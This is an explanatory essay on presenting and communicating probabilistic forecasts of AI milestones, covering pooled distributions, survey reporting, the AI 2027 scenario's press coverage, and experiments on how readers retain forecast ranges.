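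The range also shows changes that the median doesn't. In early 2025, the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 and quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. By autumn 2026, the median was only seven months later, but the early quartile was 17 months later and the late one 18 months earlier, so the community had become more confident about the date.

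The same list gives no range for yes-or-no questions. One asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any mental task people can) arrives. The list gives a "1% chance" from 168 forecasters. If 90 of them had answered 1% and the other 78 had answered 20%, the unweighted median would still be 1%, while the mean would be almost 10%. A histogram would show the second group.

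### Disagreement and uncertainty

A histogram of best estimates shows how much forecasters disagree, but not how unsure each of them is. The pooled distribution includes both. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their mean dates.

Suppose every forecaster has a standard deviation of 6 years, and their central dates differ with a standard deviation of 2 years. The pooled standard deviation is

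√(6² + 2²) = √40 ≈ 6.3 years

A histogram of the forecasters' central dates shows only how much those dates vary, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. If the forecasts are bell curves and the central dates average 2045, about 80% of those dates lie between mid-2042 and mid-2047. A reader might conclude that the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving in those five years, but the chance is only 31%.

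Reversing the two numbers gives a panel with the same pooled spread but a very different problem.

| | Unsure panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own standard deviation | 6 years | 2 years |
| Standard deviation of the central dates | 2 years | 6 years |
| Pooled standard deviation | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Width of each forecaster's 80% interval | 15.4 years | 5.1 years |
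| Width of the pooled 80% interval | 16.2 years | 16.2 years |

A minister advised by the divided panel should ask why its members disagree, because most of them must be wrong and some of their arguments may be easy to check. The minister would learn little by asking the unsure panel the same question, since its members mostly agree that nobody knows.

The table also shows that a common way of summarizing a survey can leave out nearly all the disagreement among forecasters. This method takes the median of everyone's 10% points and the median of everyone's 90% points, which gives an interval about five years wide for the divided panel. Merging the distributions first, as Metaculus does, gives an interval of 16 years. A published range should therefore come with a note on how the survey team pooled the forecasts.

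The spread in a real panel's pooled forecast can come mostly from individual uncertainty or mostly from disagreement. Karger and colleagues separated the two in their survey of the economic effects of AI. For yearly GDP growth up to 2030, about 84% of the variance in the experts' pooled forecast came from individual uncertainty and 16% from disagreement. A histogram of central forecasts would have been a poor guide to that forecast, because its standard deviation would have been about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the pooled forecast. AI experts were much more divided about the share of Americans who will be working or looking for work in 2050. Disagreement accounted for about 62% of the variance, so a histogram would have been a fairly good guide.

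Yes-or-no questions need different treatment, because a single probability already expresses a forecaster's uncertainty. If everyone answers 50%, the histogram is one tall bar. This means that everyone thinks the event is as likely to happen as not, although the bar looks like certainty.

### Two clusters and an empty middle

A pooled median can fall on a date that almost nobody expects. Suppose half the forecasters centre their distributions on 2035 and half on 2055, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. The pooled median is 2045, but the pooled chance that the milestone comes within two years of that date is only 0.4%.

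The median is also unstable in such a case. If the early cluster grows from 45% to 55% of the forecasters, the median drops from 2051 to 2039. A newspaper could report that experts had brought their forecast forward by 12 years, although nine in ten had not changed their minds.

In an example from Metaculus's explanation of its method, three forecasters give an event chances of 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community forecast is 60%. When the forecaster who said 60% withdraws, the community forecast falls to 50%, although neither remaining forecaster thinks the chance is 50%.

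When forecasts form two clusters, the median can fall between them, where few people answered, and still be accurate. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the best score that AI would reach by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the record from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, a research group that published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual score, and the median from after it was around 10% too high. The overall median was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

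This accuracy was partly luck, because it depended on how many people happened to answer before the announcement. When a histogram has two peaks, a forecaster can still publish the pooled median but should also describe the peaks: "About half of the forecasters expect the milestone around 2035, and about half around 2055."

### Reading several forecasts at once

A forecaster can also draw each forecast as its own line. Lace Padilla and colleagues tested such charts during the Covid pandemic, when dozens of research groups were predicting deaths. They found that charts worked best with no more than about six to nine lines. People also trusted a shaded interval, or a chart that showed no uncertainty, more than a chart of many forecasts.

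In *Striking a Balance*, Zou and colleagues, including Padilla, looked for a way to choose which forecast lines to keep on a chart. They used five sets of 24 to 44 real forecasts of American Covid deaths four weeks ahead, without naming the disease. For one design, they sorted the forecasts into eight clusters by where each line ended and drew one line from each. An unusual forecast could form its own cluster, so outliers stayed on the chart.

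In the first experiment, 695 people saw one of seven designs. They clicked on the chart to show how many deaths they expected, then marked the range of possible outcomes. Afterwards they saw the true figure and rated their surprise from 0 to 100.

| Design | Average error, in pixels | Width of range, in pixels | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sampled forecasts | 78 | 164 | 38 |
| All forecasts | 93 | 159 | 47 |
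| Shaded confidence interval | 96 | 154 | 53 |
| Mean only | 97 | 90 | 57 |

People who saw only the mean gave ranges little more than half as wide as those given by people who saw every forecast. This is fairly direct evidence that readers given one pooled figure underestimate the spread of the forecasts behind it. This result and the one for bare lines in inflation forecasts are both the opposite of what Joslyn and Savelli found for daily temperatures.

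The researchers ran a second experiment with 389 new participants because they had added the eight-line design seven weeks after the others and the people who saw it were younger. Eight lines again led to less error than showing every forecast, but the reduction was 11% instead of 16% and only just reached statistical significance. Surprise fell by about as much as before, and that result was much clearer.

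These results probably depend on which forecasts the researchers chose. Most forecasts pointed to the true outcome in only one of the five sets, and all the designs did well on that one. Giving every cluster one line makes unpopular forecasts more prominent, which helps when the majority is wrong. In an AI survey, the same method could give one person who expects a milestone in 2100 as much space as 20 people who expect it around 2032. A forecaster who uses it should label each line with the number of people it represents.

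Zou and colleagues also tried merging similar paths and darkening the ones that more forecasts followed, but this didn't work well. Some participants fixed on the dark lines, and one described using the highest and lowest of them as the limits of the range. Without the shading, people's ranges contained the true figure more often, but the ranges were also wider and people trusted the chart less.

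A line for each forecaster, like a histogram of best estimates, leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. A better chart for the date of an AI milestone might show eight forecasters' 80% intervals as horizontal bars, each with a mark at the median. Readers could then see how uncertain each forecaster is and how much the forecasters disagree. The pandemic experiments didn't test this design, and they were about deaths four weeks away, which may be easier to think about than a date decades away.

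### What the expert surveys lead with

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. One section has a heading that most experts expect AGI this century, with a median date of 2050. The text below the heading adds a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

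The heading leaves out a condition as well as a range. The experts first estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median answer was 80%, and the three dates apply only if the panel does agree by then. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 50%), and it reaches 50% in about 2057, assuming a straight line between the published points. Combining medians this way is approximate, but a reader who remembers 2050 as the date with even odds is probably several years too early.

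Another heading states that experts "predict" AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but the text explains that the median expert gives this a 50% chance. Superforecasters reach 50% in 2028 and the public in 2037. The text therefore shows disagreement between groups, but not how much the experts disagree among themselves.

The Institute presents its question about the importance of AI better, because the answer can't be reduced to a single date or level. Each panelist divided 100% among the levels of a scale on which credit cards are a "technology of the decade" and electricity is a "technology of the century". On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at the electricity level by 2040, a 24% chance of being one level higher and an 11% chance of reaching the top level, which leaves 30% for the lower levels.

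Even when the spread is shown, readers can mistake a share of experts for a probability. Among experts who had answered the question twice, 53% thought the electricity level was the most likely. Someone could easily write the headline "Most experts think AI will be as important as electricity", but on average the experts gave that level less than a 50% chance.

The Institute's first report on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally confused the two. It gave 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. Someone could answer 23% while being almost certain that most of the panel would choose something else. The Institute changed the wording after a reader objected.

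The AI Digest survey collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Epoch AI's main tables compare the median forecast with what happened. Only a table at the end of the appendix shows how often the outcomes fell within people's own 80% intervals.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
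| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

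An accurate median doesn't guarantee good intervals. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but nearly a quarter of the intervals did not contain the result. More of the intervals contained the result for SWE-Bench Verified, even though the median forecast was seven points too high.

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome, so the 906 intervals amount to only seven tests. Also, fewer than 40% of the people who answered each question gave a usable interval, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

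Epoch AI also treats some probabilities as if they were yes-or-no predictions. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised both. Epoch AI counts the first forecast as correct and the second as an underestimate, but events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

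### What other people quote

News stories can drop the range. In 2023, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the Metaculus community "currently predicts" the announcement of a weak form of general AI in January 2026, and that about a year earlier the predicted date had been October 2042. Both dates were medians, and the passage gave no range for either. Readers could tell that the prediction had moved by more than 16 years, but not how widely the forecasters' answers were spread at either time.

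A survey's own summary can also drop qualifications before a journalist sees it. In February 2026, the Institute announced in a blog post that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a benchmark of superforecasters' accuracy by 2028, and called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of them had also explained why beating this benchmark would mean little. For example, it includes many questions about weather and financial data, on which AI has an advantage. The full report included such doubts, but the blog post said only that the achievement's significance was debated. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its complaint about the summary is fair.

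These are single cases, and nobody seems to have counted how often journalists or officials quote a histogram instead of the median beside it. Histograms are harder to quote because a chart can't go inside a sentence. A site can help by printing a sentence beside the chart that describes the spread. For the Metaculus forecast of general AI, it could read, "The forecasters together give a 25% chance of arrival before late March 2028, a 50% chance between then and October 2036, and a 25% chance of a later date or none at all."

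## Preparing the title, the default view and the press summary

A forecaster can publish a good distribution and still see a single year in the newspapers, because people often copy what surrounds a chart instead of the chart. They take the title, the first sentence, the dates an interactive page shows when it opens, a graph from social media or a line from one of the forecaster's posts. *AI 2027* is a well-documented example. It had ranges, notes and a simulation that anyone could adjust, but in January 2026 several newspapers reported that its forecast for the arrival of superintelligence had moved back by years.

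### A year in the title

The title of AI 2027 gives the year its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their medians. When it was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They define AGI in the same way as Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

The AI 2027 team knew the title was awkward. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had rewritten the scenario in a livelier style, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that the team had kept 2027 because it was still the most likely year and changing it would be annoying. But people who went straight to the scenario's website did not see this subtitle.

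AI 2027 predicts in its first sentence that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact "over the next decade", which allows for arrival well after 2027. A journalist looking for a date will still choose the year in the title.

An equivalent title for the invented milestone forecast would be "AI 2028", although the milestone has only a 13% chance of coming that year. "AI between 2028 and 2045" is duller but gives the 80% interval. If the publication is a story about one possible future, its title can leave out the year or show that the date is an assumption, as in "If AI moves fast".

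A title is also hard to correct. The scenario's web address contains the year 2027, and a 2026 article about the team's next scenario still identified Kokotajlo by that title in its headline, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The team's November note about the mode was already in the introduction to *AI 2027* when the January articles appeared.

### The delay in the newspapers

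The AI Futures Project released its new simulation, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December 2025. On 27 January 2026 it published a correction to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc., the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The Post's headline was "The world has a few more years".

Inc.'s article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and AI kills almost everyone in only one of the two endings, in 2030.

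The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful. It described 2027 as the "most likely year" and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication. But it compared 2027 with 2034, the new model's date for superintelligence, and reported a delay. It gave readers three dates that measured different things. The year 2027 was a mode, "around 2030" was Kokotajlo's median for AGI, and 2034 came from a simulation that used Lifland's settings.

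The AI Futures Project objected to three kinds of mistake. The Guardian, Inc. and the Mirror had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. All the outlets except Inc. had compared the old mode with the new model's output, and the same four had treated Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. (Inc. seems to have made that last mistake too, since it attributed the 2034 date to Kokotajlo.)

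Each of the table's first three rows compares figures of the same kind. The medians come from the correction, and the newer modes come from Lifland's AXRP interview. Where the source gives only a year, the change is measured from the middle of that year.

| Forecast | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years later |
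| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years later |
| Most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years later |
| The comparison in the press | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |

The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later. The Independent described the delay as "about three years", which is close to the change in the medians, but the two dates it gave are seven years apart. Only about two and a half of those years reflect a change in Kokotajlo's median. Another year comes from replacing his mode with his median, and the rest comes from switching to a later milestone and another forecaster's settings.

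The forecasters accepted part of the blame, calling the comparison wrong but "tricky" because they had not displayed their old medians or new modes prominently. A journalist comparing medians would have had to search for the old ones, while the old mode was in the title. Forecasters can avoid this by printing the old and new figures side by side in each update.

Correcting the articles afterwards did not work well. The AI Futures Project team said it had written to the contact address of every publication. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article. A commenter suggested writing directly to the journalists and their editors, which might have worked better.

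### The default view

At first, the model's website showed dates based on Lifland's settings by default, because he was the model's first author. He told AXRP that journalists attributed these dates to Kokotajlo even though a label right next to the graphs named Lifland. The team then made Kokotajlo's settings the default because he is better known.

This makes it less likely that a journalist will name the wrong person, but visitors still see one forecaster's dates first. A safer default would show both forecasters' 80% intervals as bars on the same chart, with a name beside each bar, because a screenshot can easily cut off an explanation in the corner of the page.

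The default dates also left out Lifland's adjustments, which put the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the model did and AGI about 1.5 years earlier, according to the AI Futures Project. The adjusted dates should appear beside the model's dates.

Another problem was that the site calculated its dates by setting every input to its median and running the simulation once, which does not necessarily give the median date. Suppose a milestone requires two independent breakthroughs, and the wait for each has the same distribution as the wait in the invented forecast, with a median of 5 years. Setting both waits to their medians puts the milestone at 5 years, but the chance that both breakthroughs have arrived by then is only 25% (0.5 × 0.5). The median wait for the milestone is 8.6 years. A forecaster should therefore run the simulation many times with different inputs and display the median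 and range of the results.

### The graph people shared

*AI 2027* included a graph of the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. A curve ran through the results of past models and, by March 2027, reached tasks that take people years. The team also posted the graph on social media, where many people would see it without the surrounding text.

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal criticized the AI Futures Project for circulating a "false graph", because the curve looked like a result of the project's timelines model but wasn't one. The team agreed in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it should have used a run of the model or labelled the curve more clearly. Lifland had meant to replace the curve with a typical run, but ran out of time before publication.

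The team had intended to draw a simplified curve in which each doubling of task length took 15% less time than the one before. The curve is very sensitive to that percentage. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.9, and even an unlimited number of doublings takes only 4 ÷ 0.15, or about 27 months. At 10%, the total is 40 months. Someone who sees a single line can't tell how much it depends on the percentage chosen.

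The team later found a coding error that had made the published curve rise too quickly in 2025. The curve was at the edge of the range even when compared only with model runs that, like the story, reached a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. The team apologized and published a revised graph that includes actual runs.

It also argued that the mistake had understated its case. New AI models released in 2025 matched the published curve, but a typical run would have predicted slower progress that year, so a correct graph would have shown the new models further ahead of the forecast. This is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that the team had exaggerated, but the published graph still gave readers the wrong line to compare progress against.

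The difference became clear in February 2026, when the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Task length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run that matched the story, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. Progress was almost exactly on schedule, but anyone who checked it against the graph published online would have concluded that it was about a third slower than predicted.

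A graph made for sharing should show a shaded band covering many model runs, with the band's probability and the forecast date inside the image. If there is room for only one line, the label should identify it, for example as "the path in our story, not a typical run of our model".

### Comparing one forecast with the next

Forecasters' own posts can be used as evidence of how a forecast changed. The Independent presented Kokotajlo's "around 2030" remark as an explanation of the December model, but the AI Futures Project dates the remark to November. Kokotajlo was open about the uncertainty in his post, but he mentioned 2027 and 2030 without giving his old median, so readers could easily think his forecast had moved by three years. "My median for AGI has moved from 2028 to 2030" would have been harder to misread.

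Milestones can also change between updates. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028. A year later, in April 2026, his median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was mid-2028. Comparing only the two dates would hide the change of milestone, and also that three months earlier he had expected the Automated Coder in late 2029. In the April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project also moved its AGI medians about 1.5 years earlier, which reversed more than half of Kokotajlo's "delay" and a little under half of Lifland's.

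The team's November 2026 forecast for 2027 was about a different milestone and assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, but readers who follow only headlines could now think that the team moved its forecast from 2027 to 2034 and back again.

Readers can also mistake corrections to a model for news about AI. The AI Futures Project revised one of its 2025 models after two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, pointed out errors. The median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Almost all of the change came from correcting the model. When forecasters publish an update, they should state how much of the change comes from corrections and how much from new evidence.

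Subtracting one median from another can give the wrong gap between two milestones, even within a single forecast. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for the Automated Coder and AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because both forecasts have long tails of late dates. If readers are likely to want the gap, the forecaster should publish it separately.

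### Whether the year was worth it

The title may be partly to blame for the January articles. Lifland told AXRP that the name was one reason people focused on the timing more than the team had expected. He is well placed to judge, but nobody published the same scenario under another title for comparison. The story of human extinction, the missing medians and the newspapers' own habits could have produced similar headlines without a year in the title.

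The team listed only articles it objected to, so the list can't be used to estimate how common the mistakes were. The five articles aren't independent tests either, since journalists often read one another's work. Some of the distortion was beyond the team's control. The quotation in the Independent's headline came from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who told the paper that he disagreed with the scenario's timeline.

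The website named Lifland beside the dates, and the scenario's introduction explained the mode, but journalists still got both wrong. A correct explanation on the page is therefore not enough to prevent mistakes, though the episode doesn't show whether the new default or a different title would have prevented these.

The title "AI 2027" can also be defended, because a title with a range, such as "AI between 2027 and 2050", might have reached fewer people. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that part of the motivation for the scenario was to "wake up the world". According to Lifland, it received far more attention than the team's median expectation, and many readers came to accept that advanced AI could arrive soon.

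However, this argument has the same weakness as the case against the title, because nobody knows how much attention the scenario would have received under another name. Lifland thought Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a great deal to its success, so a vivid story might have found a large audience without a year in its title. The attention also had drawbacks. Some readers fixed on exactly 2027, and Inc. later accused the team of "going back on their predictions". Forecasters should not accept these drawbacks if their readers will set budgets by the date, though a campaigner might.

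### A summary for the press

A press summary should make sense when someone copies it without the chart. It needs a range, a definition of the milestone and a fair comparison with the previous forecast. The invented forecast has so far left its milestone undefined, so suppose it is the first publicly available AI that can do every desk job as well as skilled people. Suppose also that the previous forecast, issued on 1 January 2026, gave the same milestone a median wait of 8 years with the same log standard deviation. A summary could then read:

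> The first public AI able to do every desk job as well as skilled people has an 80% chance of arriving between mid-2028 and the start of 2045, a 10% chance of arriving sooner and a 10% chance of arriving later. The chance of arrival before 2030 is 30%, up from 24% in the January 2026 forecast.

This takes 63 words. The last sentence compares forecasts for the same milestone and deadline, so the change can't come from switching between a mode and a median. It also can't come from the passing of time, because a year without the milestone would by itself have lowered the 24% to 23%. The forecaster could instead have reported that the median moved from 2034 to 2032, but that would invite the headline "AI now expected in 2032".

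Some journalists will still ask for one date. The press office should prepare an answer that gives a date and its probability, such as "even odds by the start of 2032", and everyone who speaks about the forecast should use the same answer. A headline writer could still turn the summary into "Human-level AI could arrive by 2028", but would have to leave out the probability beside that date.

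## Testing whether readers kept the range

Without testing, someone who publishes a forecast with a range can only guess what readers will take from it. They can test a draft on readers before release, and afterwards count how many journalists and officials kept the range when they repeated the forecast.

### A test before release

Suppose the publisher of the invented milestone forecast wants to know whether two dates with equal weight work better than a best estimate with a range. The publisher gives each reader one of three texts at random.

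| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Best estimate alone | The median forecast for the milestone is the start of 2032. |
| Best estimate with range | The median forecast for the milestone is the start of 2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to the start of 2045. |
| Two dates | There is a one-in-four chance that the milestone will come by mid-2029, and a three-in-four chance that it will come by late 2036. |

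The first group shows what people believe and decide when they have only one figure. These readers can't pass on a range they never saw, so the publisher should compare retellings from the other two groups.

The text then disappears from the screen, and everyone answers the same questions in the same order:

1. Tell a colleague in one sentence what the forecast was.
2. Which date or dates did the forecast give?
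3. What are the earliest and latest dates that would not surprise you?
4. According to the forecast, what is the chance that the milestone comes before 2030?
5. By what date should a ministry be ready?

The retelling comes first because the later questions reveal that the forecast had a range. The fourth question has a correct answer, 30%. Readers have to estimate it from the dates in their text, so the publisher could accept anything from 20% to 40%.

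The last question also has a best answer if the publisher states the costs. If being caught unprepared again costs the ministry nine units a year and being ready too soon costs one, then choosing mid-2028 costs 7.3 units on average. Choosing the median, the start of 2032, costs 15.2, about twice as much as necessary. The earlier date in the two-date text, mid-2029, costs 8.2, so a reader who uses the early end of either range does well.

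All groups should see the same questions and answer formats, because differences in either can change the answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of AI researchers, found that people who named a year for each of several fixed probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities for fixed years. In an informal poll of about 570 Americans, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found that people gave substantially lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Two of the buttons covered "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more normal.

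A few interviews before a survey can catch questions that people misunderstand. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) tried out its new questions on AI researchers and students before running the survey.

A publisher can't recruit hundreds of ministers, but it can recruit test readers who are more like them than a general sample of the public. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), for example, ran a survey experiment on 2,000 British and American managers for *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*.

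### How many readers

Suppose 60% of the readers who see the best estimate with its range retell only a single year, and the publisher wants to detect a fall to 50% among those who see two dates. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the formats don't differ, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Those choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on a standard bell curve. The number of readers needed in each group is

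(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 385 readers per group, or 1,155 for three groups. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, so detecting a fall to 55% takes about 1,530 per group. Detecting a fall to 40% takes only 95. A publisher who recruits 100 readers per group can detect a large improvement but will probably miss a modest one.

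The publisher should also repeat the recall question a week later, since readers rarely act on a forecast while it is in front of them. If a fifth of participants don't come back, the publisher needs to start with 482 per group. A five-minute test on 1,155 people would cost about £3,500 plus the survey platform's fees. This assumes the same rate of pay as for some of the British participants in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, who received £1.20 for a two-minute survey, according to AI Impacts.

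### Passing the forecast down a chain

Most officials get a forecast from someone who got it from someone else. A chain test imitates this by giving one reader's summary to the next reader to summarize, for three or four steps. Psychologists call the method serial reproduction. Xu and Griffiths, in *How memory biases affect information transmission*, trace it to Frederic Bartlett, who used it with pictures and stories in the 1930s.

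Small differences between formats grow along the chain. If 80% of readers pass on the range at each step, and nobody restores it once it is lost, 51% of chains still have it after three steps. If 70% pass it on, 34% of chains still have it. The publisher should base the sample size on the number of chains, not the number of readers, because people in the same chain aren't independent.

The closest thing to such a test with forecasts involves only one retelling. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) ran online experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. They earned more if their message affected listeners' beliefs in the same way as the original. Other people heard either the original or the retelling. The researchers varied whether each forecast predicted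 a rise or a fall, and how reliable it sounded.

Retelling removed 34% of the information about which way the forecast pointed and 91% of the information about how reliable it was. Only about a third of the messages mentioned reliability. Speakers left it out because it didn't come to mind while they were talking. They hadn't forgotten it, since they could report it accurately when the researchers asked. Brevity wasn't the cause either, since long messages were no better. When speakers saw a reminder on the recording screen to pass on both the direction and the reliability, the difference between the two losses disappeared.

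The result held when the forecasts gave a percentage-point estimate and a percentage confidence, which is fairly close to an AI forecast with a stated probability. Retelling may affect a range of dates differently, because the range is part of the prediction as well as a sign of how much to trust it. Retelling also made reliable forecasts seem less reliable, so the loss doesn't always produce overconfidence.

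The finding about the reminder is the most useful one for a ministry. A briefing template with a blank line marked "range and condition" would remind officials to include both as they write, and it would be easy to try. The publisher can test the template by giving it to half of the chains.

### Counting retellings after release

Before releasing a forecast, a publisher should write down the search terms and period it will use to decide which articles and official documents to count. It should then count every text that mentions the forecast, treating reprints as one text. A list of only the faulty articles, like the AI Futures Project's from January 2026, isn't enough.

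Two people then fill in a sheet like this one for each text, without seeing each other's answers.

| Item | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Range | "between mid-2028 and the start of 2045" | "in 2032", "as early as 2028" |
| Probability | "an 80% chance", "even odds by 2032" | "could", "is expected to" |
| Condition | "if nobody deliberately slows AI development" | No mention of a slowdown |
| Milestone | "AI able to do every desk job as well as skilled people" | "human-level AI", "superintelligence" |
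| Comparison | "30% before 2030, up from 24%" | "moved from 2034 to 2028" (a median against a mode) |

Researchers should code an article's headline and opening sentence separately from the rest. Tadepalli's article on the November forecast, for example, gave the range but left it out when summing up. A single code for the whole article would show that the range appeared, but not what a hurried reader would remember.

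High agreement between the two coders can overstate how reliable their coding is. If each marks the range as lost in 80% of texts, they will agree on 68% of texts by chance alone, so 90% agreement is only 22 percentage points above chance.

The first texts to code are the publisher's own summary and press release, because these can drop qualifiers before journalists are involved. Graeber and colleagues cite a RAND review of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, which found that the executive summary had dropped several of the full report's qualifiers.

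Counts usually cover few articles. If 12 of 20 articles leave out the range, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, and even that assumes the journalists didn't copy one another. A count also can't show that the format was responsible, since the publisher released only one version. A publisher with a busy website can test the effect of the format by showing visitors different versions at random. BBC News did this for van der Bles and colleagues in October 2019, using three versions of an article on new labour market figures.

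### Experiments with AI forecasts

No published experiment seems to have compared how people understand the same AI forecast when it is presented in different formats. Researchers have tested whether dates, figures and arguments about AI change people's minds, and the effects were mostly small.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to testing the effect of a single year. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts, in which experts predicted that AI would replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining. Together, the three texts raised concern about technological unemployment but didn't change policy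 preferences. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 text clearly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because it was more believable.

This suggests that a single early year in a headline may affect public opinion less than forecasters fear or hope. But if the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Every treated group also saw a single year without a range, so the experiment can't show whether a range would have been more believable than "2026".

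People also resist quoted percentages. In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) told some workers in the United States and Japan that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and told others 47%. The workers gave their own forecasts before and after reading this. The two figures differ by 33 points, but the researchers' estimates imply that this difference shifted ten-year forecasts by only about 2 points in the United States and 4 in Japan. Many participants (46% in the United States and 59% in Japan) didn't change their ten-year forecast at all. The anchoring effect here is far weaker than the one Tversky and Kahneman got from a wheel of fortune, probably because these workers had already committed to an answer.

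The original studies estimated the share of jobs "exposed" to automation, but in their experiment Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" because they thought readers would interpret "exposed" in different ways. They disclose the change, but the milestone would still count as lost on the coding sheet.

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement, which contained no numbers, about the economic effects of AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted governments to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A balanced statement, which described the future as uncertain and gave both possibilities, raised it by 4.0. Admitting uncertainty therefore didn't persuade readers that no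 action was needed, though the statement also promised policies, which may have influenced them.

Arguments about AI risk can move people further, at least those who choose to listen. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event at which Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer twice. The median jumped because participants had to choose among wide ranges and the middle person moved up one range. The share who felt very or completely confident in their answer also rose, from 17% to 28%, although experts disagree widely on the question. The study had no control group, and Soares co-wrote the paper.

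In the AI Impacts poll, reading an argument raised the average probability by only about 1.3 points, and a deliberately irrelevant argument about AI and music had a similar effect to the others. The argument from expert opinion did worst. It mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, while participants' own average was 24%. A commenter suggested that the 5% figure had pulled participants' estimates down, which would be ordinary anchoring, but the poll wasn't designed to test this.

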